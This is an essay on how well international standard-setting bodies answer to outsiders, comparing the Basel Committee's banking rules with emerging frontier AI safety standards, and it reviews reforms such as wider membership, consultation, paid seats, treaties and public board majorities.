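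For frontier AI, the claim that informal forums escape accountability is mostly a forecast. The EU's code of practice has legal weight, and a few American states have turned companies' own practices into legal duties, but the G7's code of conduct, the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration so far bind nobody. Saying that these forums already rule frontier AI without accountability exaggerates their power.

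Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar of international law, gave the strongest answer to the worry about control in *A New World Order* (2004). The people who meet in networks like the Basel Committee are national officials with superiors, budgets and parliaments at home, and they still answer to those parliaments when they work abroad. In her view, legislatures should hold officials to account for their work abroad as they do for their work at home, and the networks would then not need a world parliament above them.

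American practice partly supports her view. The Federal Reserve's head of supervision reports to Congress on the Basel rules, and domestic opposition led the agencies to soften their 2023 draft. The EU has kept an exemption that reviewers in Basel condemned. These cases suggest that governments can refuse to follow rules agreed in Basel.

Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, thinks that legislatures have only nominal control over the Basel Committee. Its members come from independent agencies, and although legislatures usually have to approve its agreements, the subject is so technical that few legislators can judge them. This overstates the problem in the United States, where, as Lall also notes, Congress criticised American regulators for putting regional banks at a disadvantage under Basel II. Legislators can follow a technical rule when banks in their districts explain what it will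 cost, but depositors seldom send anyone to explain their side.

The bigger problem for Slaughter's answer is that the departures come from the United States and the EU, which have large markets and seats on the Basel Committee. Refusing can be harder for a small country. Suppose its banks owe foreign lenders $2 billion, and lenders would charge 0.2 percentage points more if the regulator rejected Basel III, adding $4 million a year in interest. If writing and supervising the new rules costs $1.5 million, the regulator will adopt them even if they do nothing to make local banks safer. Ethiopia stayed out of Basel II and III for many years, but it had less to lose than most because it barred foreign banks and its own banks borrowed little from abroad.

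Slaughter's mechanism also requires an official who took part in the forum and whom parliament can question. If a country has no seat in Basel, its parliament can ask the central bank governor why he copied a standard, but he had no part in writing it. The departures from Basel therefore show that control survives in countries with both a seat and a large market, and that the accountability deficit is in the other countries.

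### Whether banks captured the Basel Committee

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its rules in its own interest and against the public's. The Basel II negotiations of 1998 to 2004 are the best-studied possible case of it, and the two main studies disagree.

Lall traced the process through Committee documents, press releases and interviews, comparing the Committee's first proposals with the industry's requests and the final text. On the four provisions he compared, the final text followed the industry's recommendation. For instance, the Committee first proposed using outside credit ratings to help set risk weights. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for the world's largest banks, wanted banks to use their own internal ratings, and the Committee agreed. The Committee also dropped a planned charge for the risks of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out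 if a borrower defaults, after a derivatives industry association objected.

The results favoured large banks. The Committee had promised not to lower the overall level of capital. Its last impact study before the rules took effect found that capital requirements would fall by up to 26.7 per cent for large banks using the most advanced internal models and rise by 1.7 per cent for smaller banks using the standard weights.

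Lall attributes this to timing. The IIF's managing director was a friend of the Committee's chairman, William McDonough, and the IIF set up a group to advise on the new accord before negotiations began. Community banks in the United States did not notice what was happening until 2001, when the second draft already contained the internal ratings. Regulators in developing countries were also too late. When five of them protested at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

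The order of events is weaker evidence than it looks. Lall links the Committee's earlier acceptance of value-at-risk models to a confidential dialogue that the IIF's director and a previous chairman agreed to start in March 1995. But the Committee published its proposal to accept the models in April, so officials must have written most of it by March. The Committee could also have had a good reason to want internal ratings, since Basel I's single weight for all company loans had encouraged risky lending.

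Kevin Young reached a more cautious conclusion. His doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), examined the industry's national and transnational campaigns over Basel II and how the success of each related to its content and context. In a later article, *Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012), he used archives and interviews with participants and found that banks had remarkable access to the Basel Committee, but that this access did not reliably give them influence.

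The final accord partly supports Young's account. Large banks wanted to use full models of their whole loan portfolios, but the Committee refused and kept control of the formulas. Despite strong objections, it also introduced a charge for operational risk (losses from fraud, errors and system failures), though it cut the target from 20 to 12 per cent of minimum capital. Young's picture is probably more representative because he looked at campaigns that failed as well as those that worked, while Lall chose the provisions that best explain why the accord failed. But Lall's provisions were more important, and defeats elsewhere matter less to a lobby that wins on internal ratings.

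A newer study, *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022), tests capture on a larger scale. It covers the positions that regulators from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan took on 30 issues in Basel II and III. The Committee negotiates in secret, but a trade journal had published leaked accounts of the regulators' positions. The banks' positions were public because they had answered the consultations. The study compared how each regulator behaved on different issues and how different regulators behaved on the same issue.

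A regulator was 30 per cent more likely to oppose a proposal if the country's largest banks, its "national champions", opposed it. The effect grew to 45 per cent when the champions objected and foreign banks were neutral. Small banks' views had no effect, even in countries where they together had more of the market. Regulators who had once worked for a large bank followed the champions most closely. The Committee works by consensus, so opposition from one important country can stall a proposal. Such opposition weakened or delayed 11 of the 30 proposals.

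Haselmann and colleagues also analysed about 2,000 speeches and found that central bankers' tone changed when a proposal threatened their own national champions. One such proposal was the output floor, which limits how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using internal models. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, the head of bank supervision at Germany's central bank, called the floor "a reasonable approach". Thirteen months later he said that one of Germany's aims in the negotiations was to avoid an output floor.

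Leaked positions may contain errors, and the study cannot fully separate lobbying from honest agreement, since a regulator who used to work at a bank may see risk as bankers do. That hardly matters for accountability, because if regulators tend to side with the banks they know, outsiders need a way to challenge them whatever the reason. But the findings count against the strongest version of the charge. Nineteen of the 30 proposals survived without weakening or serious delay, and the Committee adopted an output floor in 2017 despite German resistance.

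The leaked positions also suggest a different kind of capture from the one Lall described. He saw big banks of every nationality set against small ones, whereas these positions show regulators defending their own country's banks against foreign rivals. Rival lobbies sometimes block each other, which can act as a partial check, but this doesn't protect people whose country has no national champion or no seat on the Committee. The same pattern seems to have continued after 2008. According to Lall's *Ensuring Equitable Reform in Global Financial Governance*, the Committee progressively weakened its Basel III proposals between 2009 and 2011 under pressure from the IIF and similar groups.

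### Who writes AI standards and who is missing

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against business lobbying, published *Bias Baked In*, a count of who sat on JTC 21. Of the committee's 143 members, 55 per cent (about 79) worked for companies or consultancies and 9 per cent (about 13) represented civil society.

The group has a cause to promote, and its head count does not measure voting power, because national standards bodies cast the votes. Not all consultants work for large technology firms. Companies also have the people who know how the systems work, and they will have to use the standard. But standards committees do most of their work in drafting, in long technical meetings where whoever brings a text has an advantage. Thirteen people cannot attend all of those meetings, and civil society groups usually need outside money to send anyone.

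The count shows that the committee is unrepresentative, but not that companies captured it. To show capture, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts with what companies asked for, as Lall did for Basel II. The clause on acceptable risk would be the most informative one to trace through the drafts.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, examines which countries took part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the Bletchley declaration and the Council of Europe's treaty. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 of the UN's 193 members (61 per cent), mostly in the global South, took part in none.

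Two years later, governments have more places to talk about AI. Every UN member can attend the new Global Dialogue. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris AI summit's statement in February 2025, and nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration a year later. But the G7's Hiroshima code has 66 supporters, so at least 127 UN members are still outside it.

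The smaller the group, the closer it usually is to a test or rule. Kenya was the only African founding member of the network of testing institutes. Nine governments signed the Paris Declaration, and one signed the White House accord. The 118 have gained considerable access to declarations but very little to the work that might later become requirements. This does them little harm while the texts are not binding. It would matter if buyers, lenders or foreign regulators began to require the standards, because the drafting would already be over, as it was for the regulators who went to Cape Town.

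### Companies that sign beside governments

Frontier AI changes the problem in several ways, most visibly in that companies now sign the texts. Banks lobbied the Basel Committee, but only officials could adopt a standard. In Paris, governments needed the companies' consent to list them as signatories. A developer that helps decide how much outside testing is "appropriate" is helping write the standard by which others will judge it.

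The ten Dumfries House Principles are newer still, and no government helped write them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed them in early December 2026. King Charles III had invited interested parties to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations, drafted the framework. Neither a constitutional monarch nor a private foundation can make a company explain a breach, so public reputation is the only one of the seven mechanisms with much force here.

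Company signatures still have some value, because accountability needs a standard that both sides recognise. A company that has signed one can no longer claim that it never accepted the duty. The signature makes an account of the company's conduct easier to demand, but does not establish who may demand it.

In the planned Standards Authority, the companies would both write the standard and run the body that applies it. According to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Information, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government did more. The draft order for a public regulator had stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The Authority would itself set the benchmarks that decide which models need an evaluation. Meta and many developers of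 open models would probably escape the first round, but people in the industry fear that the Authority could keep open-model developers out of standard-setting.

The working group has considered well-known outsiders to lead it, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, though it had not approached everyone on the list. A respected chair would have a reputation to protect and could embarrass the companies by resigning. This would constrain the companies only weakly, because they would choose the successor. According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, so the body faced public criticism before it existed.

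### Evaluations that outsiders cannot see

The first stage of accountability is information, and much of the information about frontier models is secret. American officials test the models on classified benchmarks, and under the White House accord an outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The board answers to shareholders, and Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm benefits at outsiders' expense.

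Secret work can still be subject to oversight. Parliamentary committees question intelligence agencies behind closed doors, and the committees of Congress that oversee the National Security Agency could ask about its AI benchmarks. But secrecy prevents agencies from accounting for their work to anyone without clearance, including foreign governments, researchers and the public. Research on the Basel Committee suggests how much outsiders could miss. The Committee published its rules, its impact studies and the banks' comments, yet outsiders learned how regulators had behaved only through a leak. For frontier AI, outsiders may not see even the rules or the results.

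### People who are exposed but not bound

The deficit argument concerns people bound by a rule, but the people with most at stake in a frontier AI standard are often not bound by it. A safety threshold binds a developer in California, but if it is too lax, the victim of an engineered disease may live in Peru. Peru's government can reject Basel III for its own banks, and this freedom to refuse gave Slaughter's side its best evidence. That freedom does not protect Peruvians from a disease that somebody designed elsewhere with the help of a poorly protected model.

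The United States, the only country whose government signed the White House accord, has about 4 per cent of the world's population. If a harm fell evenly on everyone, about 96 of every 100 victims would live elsewhere. Real harms would fall unevenly, and probably more heavily on countries with weak health systems. Victims outside the United States have the strongest claim under the participation model but none under the delegation model, because they never gave the companies or the American president any power.

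Good results are also a weaker defence of informal forums in AI than in banking. Banks fail fairly often, so regulators eventually learn whether a rule works. Suppose one AI standard leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and another leaves 0.1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent under the first and 99 per cent under the second. After ten such years, the public would have learned almost nothing about which standard it had, although the first is ten times as dangerous.

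In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the Swedish political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that the usual view treats AI governance as a way to get good outcomes and avoid bad ones, and so overlooks how people make the decisions. In their account, political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and much of the existing global governance of AI falls short of it.

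There is no global electorate to supply the minimum. Grant and Keohane thought worldwide democratic control was premature for this reason, and they preferred to strengthen whatever mechanisms already worked. Their objection is strong against a world parliament for AI, but much weaker against the smaller demand that someone who represents the people exposed should be able to see the evidence behind a threshold and require an answer. Peru's government could play this role, but it has no standing to question the companies or the officials who test their models.

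## Reforms that have been tried and what they fixed

Peru could question the people who set a frontier AI standard if it had a seat on the body that wrote it, a right to comment on the draft or a treaty to invoke. Reformers have tried each of these in finance or product standards, and have also given parliaments more control and put outsiders on boards. Most of these reforms gave people more information or a chance to speak, but few let outsiders block a text.

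### Wider membership

A country that joins a forum can question the other members as a peer, and its parliament gains an official whom it can summon. In March 2009, in response to a call from the G20 leaders, the Basel Committee invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, South Korea, Mexico and Russia to join (Basel Committee 2009). That June it added Singapore, Hong Kong and the remaining G20 countries, growing from 13 jurisdictions to 27 in three months. The trade-press report *Basel Committee extends membership to G-20* suggests that the Committee also expanded to avoid losing influence to the new Financial Stability Board, which already included the whole G20. In 2011 the Board set up regional groups for about 70 other jurisdictions, which can discuss its work but do not make decisions.

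The newcomers probably changed some details of Basel III's 30-day stress rule, since the old members had little need of two of its clauses. Banks meet the rule mostly by holding government bonds, but Australia's government had borrowed too little for its banks to buy enough of them. One clause lets such countries offer banks a line of credit from the central bank instead, as Australia and South Africa both did. The other, in the 2013 version, lets supervisors count sharia-compliant securities for banks whose religious rules forbid interest, which matters in Saudi Arabia and Indonesia.

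There is less evidence that the expansion changed larger matters. The hardest bargaining over capital was still mainly between the Americans and the Europeans, and the three chairmen after Wellink, the Dutchman who announced the expansion, were also Europeans, two Swedes and a Spaniard. The new members had already joined when bank lobbying weakened the Basel III proposals. *The Political Economy of Basle II*, written before the expansion, had warned that a captured Committee's rules would reduce lending to developing economies and make the remaining lending more prone to sudden stops. Membership solved the problem for the 14 jurisdictions that joined, but most developing economies still have no seat, and South Africa is the only African member.

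### Public consultation

Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart named a family of remedies in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005). They observed that much global regulation is administration, whether it is done by officials' networks, treaty bodies or private associations, and that domestic administrative law already has ways to control administrators. An American agency, for example, must publish a draft rule, invite comments and give reasons, and a court can strike the rule down. Global administrative law is the emerging set of such duties for international bodies, covering transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and review.

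The Basel Committee has adopted the first two. It publishes drafts and most of the letters it receives, but nobody outside can review whether it answered them. The letters come mainly from people whose job is to write them. When the Committee consulted on a machine-readable format for banks' risk disclosures, three trade associations replied jointly with *IIF/ISDA/GFMA Public Comment on the Basel Committee's Consultative Document* (2026). One of them, the Institute of International Finance, has about 400 members in more than 60 countries. Public-interest groups also write, but few can answer every paper. Better Markets (2024), a Washington group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, commented on the use of climate scenarios in bank supervision.

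Domestic consultations give affected groups a second chance to influence how an international standard applies to them. Before the EU wrote the last part of Basel III into law, it asked for comments, and the World Council of Credit Unions, which represents small lenders owned by their customers, responded in January 2020 (*Implementing the final Basel III reforms in the EU*, 2020). The standard was already two years old, so the credit unions could ask for exemptions in Europe but could hardly change the standard elsewhere.

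Letters from industry won banks a lesser concession on the Basel Committee's crypto rules, but not the main change they wanted. In 2021 the Committee proposed a risk weight of 1,250 per cent for bitcoin. At the 8 per cent minimum capital ratio, a bank with $10 million of bitcoin would need $10 million of capital. The Committee agreed to reconsider after industry protests, but eight trade associations objected to the second draft as well, according to Finextra's *Industry pushes back again on Basel Committee crypto plans*. The final standard of December 2022 kept the 1,250 per cent weight for unhedged bitcoin, but replaced a fixed extra charge for the technology's risks with one that supervisors can impose where they see a need.

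Consultation lets people participate but does not itself provide accountability, though the letters they submit can help with that later. Haselmann and colleagues needed such letters to compare regulators' positions with those of the banks.

### Paid seats in European standardisation

Consumers and workers seldom have the money to attend years of committee meetings, so the EU pays organisations to do it for them. Under Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), an organisation qualifies for funding if it is non-profit and has a mandate from national groups in at least two thirds of the member states. The four that qualify are ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, the trade union confederation ETUC, and Small Business Standards. They may take part directly in European committees (KAN, *Annex III organizations*). Since 2017, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have also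 had the right to submit a formal opinion on a draft standard, but the national standards bodies still cast the votes (CEN-CENELEC).

The European Commission's 2025 evaluation found that the regulation had improved the delivery of standards but that balanced participation remained a major challenge, according to ECOS (2025). The unions think industry still predominates (ETUC). In *For a standardisation governance act*, the consumer bodies ANEC and BEUC (2024) called the system ill-equipped for the risks of AI. All these critics are parties to the dispute, but JTC 21's membership supports their criticism, since 13 of its 143 members come from civil society. The paid seats do get information out. For example, an ETUC newsletter (2025) reported two recent decisions by CEN-CENELEC's Technical Board about the AI committee, which outsiders would otherwise have struggled to follow.

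Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the standards bodies need not disclose who writes the AI standards and do not publish minutes, and that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests (International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). The Commission had already told the group that transparency was a key principle of the standards bodies and that their code of conduct was mandatory (European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025)). The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry, received a detailed reply in February 2026 and inspected documents. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, but she cannot give orders, and by then the first AI standard had had legal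 effect for six weeks.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace Regulation (EU) 1025/2012. The replacement would strengthen the duty to include small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, and add requirements on transparency and accountability, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It would also set firmer deadlines and let companies use interim texts to support a claim that they comply with the law. These changes conflict, since an interim text might take effect before the paid representatives had commented on the final one. ANEC has warned that faster procedures must not make standard-setting less inclusive (CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*). Small-business groups welcomed the aims but asked for stronger representation (SBS, SMEunited and EBC's *Joint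 position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member governments have yet to examine the proposal.

### Parliaments

Parliaments have the strongest sanction, since they can refuse to make a text law, but they usually see the text last. Large European companies report their profits under accounting standards written by a private board in London. The Commission adopts each standard into EU law, and since 2008 the Parliament has been able to object within three months. It seems never to have blocked a standard, and has had more influence by asking questions. In 2007, before the Commission adopted a standard on how companies report on their divisions, the Parliament made it study the standard's effects. In April 2008 the Parliament criticised the board's governance, and the following year the foundation behind the board accepted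 a monitoring board of public authorities, which approves the foundation's trustees. American and Japanese regulators had also wanted a monitoring board, so the Parliament deserves only part of the credit.

Political control does not always serve the public. In October 2008 the Commission threatened to write its own exemption for banks that were losing money on their securities. The accounting board gave way within days, skipping its usual consultation, and let banks reclassify some assets so that falling prices no longer reduced their profits. This spared Deutsche Bank a loss of about €800 million in one quarter.

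The European Parliament has more power over the Basel standards because it and the member governments legislate on them jointly. In 2013 it used that power to add a cap on bankers' bonuses that was not in the Basel text.

Members of the US Congress have tried to control the negotiators. In January 2017 Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican on the House Financial Services Committee, told the Federal Reserve to stop taking part in international forums until the new administration had reviewed its aims. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Fed, replied that it had the authority to take part and that the forums' agreements were not binding. Her answer was legally correct, but it showed how non-binding agreements protect negotiators from scrutiny.

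Legislation worked better than the letter. A 2018 law required the Treasury and the Fed to report and testify on international insurance talks, and to study the effects of a global capital standard for insurers before agreeing to one. When the international insurance supervisors adopted their standard in 2024, they accepted an American method as an equivalent way of meeting it. Congress can also act before an international forum does. In 2010 it barred regulators from letting large banks use their own models to reduce capital requirements below those of the standard rules, seven years before the Basel Committee adopted its own limit, the output floor. These controls work for countries with large markets, and a parliament in a smaller one, such as Kenya's, would gain little by copying them.

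### Public majorities on boards

Outsiders on a board supervise an organisation from within. The best record of this reform comes from FINRA and its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. When the SEC punished the association in 1996 for failing to police the Nasdaq dealers, it also required the association to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry. But customers' costs fell because of rules the SEC introduced in 1997, which let customers' own offers compete with the dealers' prices. Michael Barclay and colleagues (1999) found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrank by about 30 per cent.

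The new boards did not prevent later failures. Between 2003 and 2005 the association received warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion. FINRA's board commissioned a review in 2009 and published its finding that staff had missed several chances to stop him. A board of brokers might not have done so. Lawyers who represent investors complained in 2017 that many of FINRA's public governors had ties to finance. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a related problem, "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and the board's attention shifts with them.

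### Separating who writes, who funds and who tests

Vinh Nguyen used to be chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, Elham Tabassi advised the American standards agency NIST on AI, and Kat Duffy works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations. They published their proposal in July 2026, while the White House was still considering a FINRA-style regulator. They thought the form was reasonable but saw five open questions:

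- Independence: industry money creates a conflict of interest, as it did when the issuers of bonds paid for their own credit ratings before 2008.
- National security: the body would hold early access to every leading model, so foreign spies would target it, and intelligence agencies might take it over.
- Legitimacy: allies would hesitate to accept an American body funded by industry, and the public would distrust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.
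- Access and talent: companies now decide what evaluators may see, and most of the people who can test the models work for companies.
- Measurement: nobody has a settled method for testing frontier models, and the models change between tests.

The main proposal is to split the work three ways. One group, funded entirely from outside the industry, would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest organisations would run the evaluations, with the research institute RAND covering security, for example, and the Center for Democracy & Technology covering civil rights. Companies would have to promise funding and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats.

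This would deal with the weakness that public governors left in place, because no company could threaten the budget of the people writing its rules. But Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would pay for the specifications. One possible model is American accounting, where since 2002 the law has required listed companies to pay a fee that funds the accounting standards board, which used to depend partly on donations. The money still comes from industry, but no company can withhold it. Such a fee needs a statute, and the companies are now building the Standards Authority without one.

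Tabassi also explained on the *Lawfare Daily* podcast why measurement is more than a technical detail (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Drug regulators could rely on clinical trials, whereas an AI body would have to develop its measurement methods while using them. A test required for release also becomes a training target, because training a model to pass is easier than making it safe. And when a certifier announces that a model has passed, the public takes that to mean it is safe. For these reasons, the proposal would certify a developer's processes and monitoring, and would label early results as provisional.

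### Anchoring in a treaty

A treaty adds a public negotiation, a vote in parliament and a legal duty. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Companies, academics and civil society groups attended the negotiations as observers. The convention requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Dutch government treaty database).

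The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe). The EU is not a member, so at least four more signatories must ratify. If the fourth ratified on 15 January 2027, the convention would start to apply on 1 May.

The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention lets each party choose whether to apply its principles to private firms or address the firms' risks by other suitable means. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, so its companies gained few new duties.

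The convention does not require governments to apply it to national security work, and it sets no threshold for dangerous models. It has so far done little to hold the makers of frontier standards to account. Ordinary EU law has done more, because it lets the Court of Justice interpret harmonised standards.

### One standard from draft to market

Suppose three American companies write a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The test has 1,000 requests, all in English, and a model passes if it answers no more than 10. One model answers five of them in English but 60 when the same requests are in Swahili. It still passes, so Kenya, where many people speak Swahili, has reason to object to the test.

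The standard begins as a voluntary text, and the EU later adopts it. Google's proposal for an American body would likewise start with voluntary reviews and later make them a condition of release in the United States.

| Step | Who has reason to object | What would give them standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The companies draft the test | Kenya, and developers outside the group | Reserved seats, or a separate body to write specifications |
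| 2. They publish the draft | Anyone who reads it | Notice and comment, with a duty to give reasons |
| 3. Their board adopts the test | Outside members of the board | A public majority |
| 4. The Commission asks CEN-CENELEC to turn it into a European standard | European consumers, workers and small firms | Paid seats, formal opinions and the national bodies' votes |
| 5. The Commission publishes the reference, so that models that pass are presumed to comply | European governments and members of parliament | A formal objection under the 2012 regulation |
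| 6. The AI Office keeps a model that fails off the market | Its developer | The EU's courts |

After step 3, only Europeans or the developer can use the remedies in the table. A French consumer group might get French added at step 4, but nobody involved at that step has a reason to ask for Swahili. Kenya could comment at step 2 if it noticed the draft. It could also join the Council of Europe's convention once that is in force, but the convention would give it no say over the test.

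Acting on an objection takes more work the later it comes. At step 1, the companies could translate the requests and check them in a few weeks. After step 5, someone would have to revise a European standard. The Commission says developing one takes six years on average, and it hopes to cut that to four. Reserved seats at the start would therefore do more for Kenya than any later right, and they have the shortest track record of the remedies.

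### The cost in speed and secrecy

Each remedy adds time. A 90-day consultation and two months to answer the comments take five months, and a developer may have released a stronger model by then. European politicians have lost patience with slow standard-setting even in industries that change more slowly than AI. The Commission lists delays in setting standards among the "Terrible Ten", its name for the worst barriers in the single market (KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*).

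Secrecy also limits consultation, because a body cannot safely publish its list of dangerous requests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings shared only with the developer, and classified details of what a model can do. The body would have to set these levels at the outset, because secrecy tends to spread without defined limits.

The two drawbacks are smaller than they seem if the body separates the design of the test from its contents. In the example, the public could debate the choice of languages and the pass mark of 990 without seeing the requests. Those choices change slowly, so a five-month consultation on them would do little harm, and testers could meanwhile replace the requests in private every few weeks. In an emergency, a body that had to act within days could adopt a temporary rule that would lapse unless it consulted afterwards.

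### Whether reform protects bodies that should go

The Indian legal scholar B. S. Chimni raised a more basic objection in *Co-option and Resistance* (2005). He argued that global administrative law improves procedures, and that fairer procedures can make unjust rules look acceptable without changing them. He did not reject the project, because poor countries can also use procedural rights to resist. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether the process allowed democratic control, the Commission pointed to a code of conduct, which is a small example of what Chimni feared. The Basel Committee's expansion may be a larger example, if wider membership weakened demands for a different kind of body.

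The objection is persuasive only if there is a better replacement. For world banking rules the obvious candidate is a treaty organisation, but the convention on AI shows how long even a modest treaty takes. The objection is stronger within a single country, where a public agency is a realistic alternative to an industry body. The order of events therefore matters for the Standards Authority, which does not yet exist. If its founders appoint a few respected outsiders, legislators may decide they can wait to act. In 1996 the brokers' association accepted outsiders because a public agency with legal power over it demanded them, and that agency could later check whether they made a difference.
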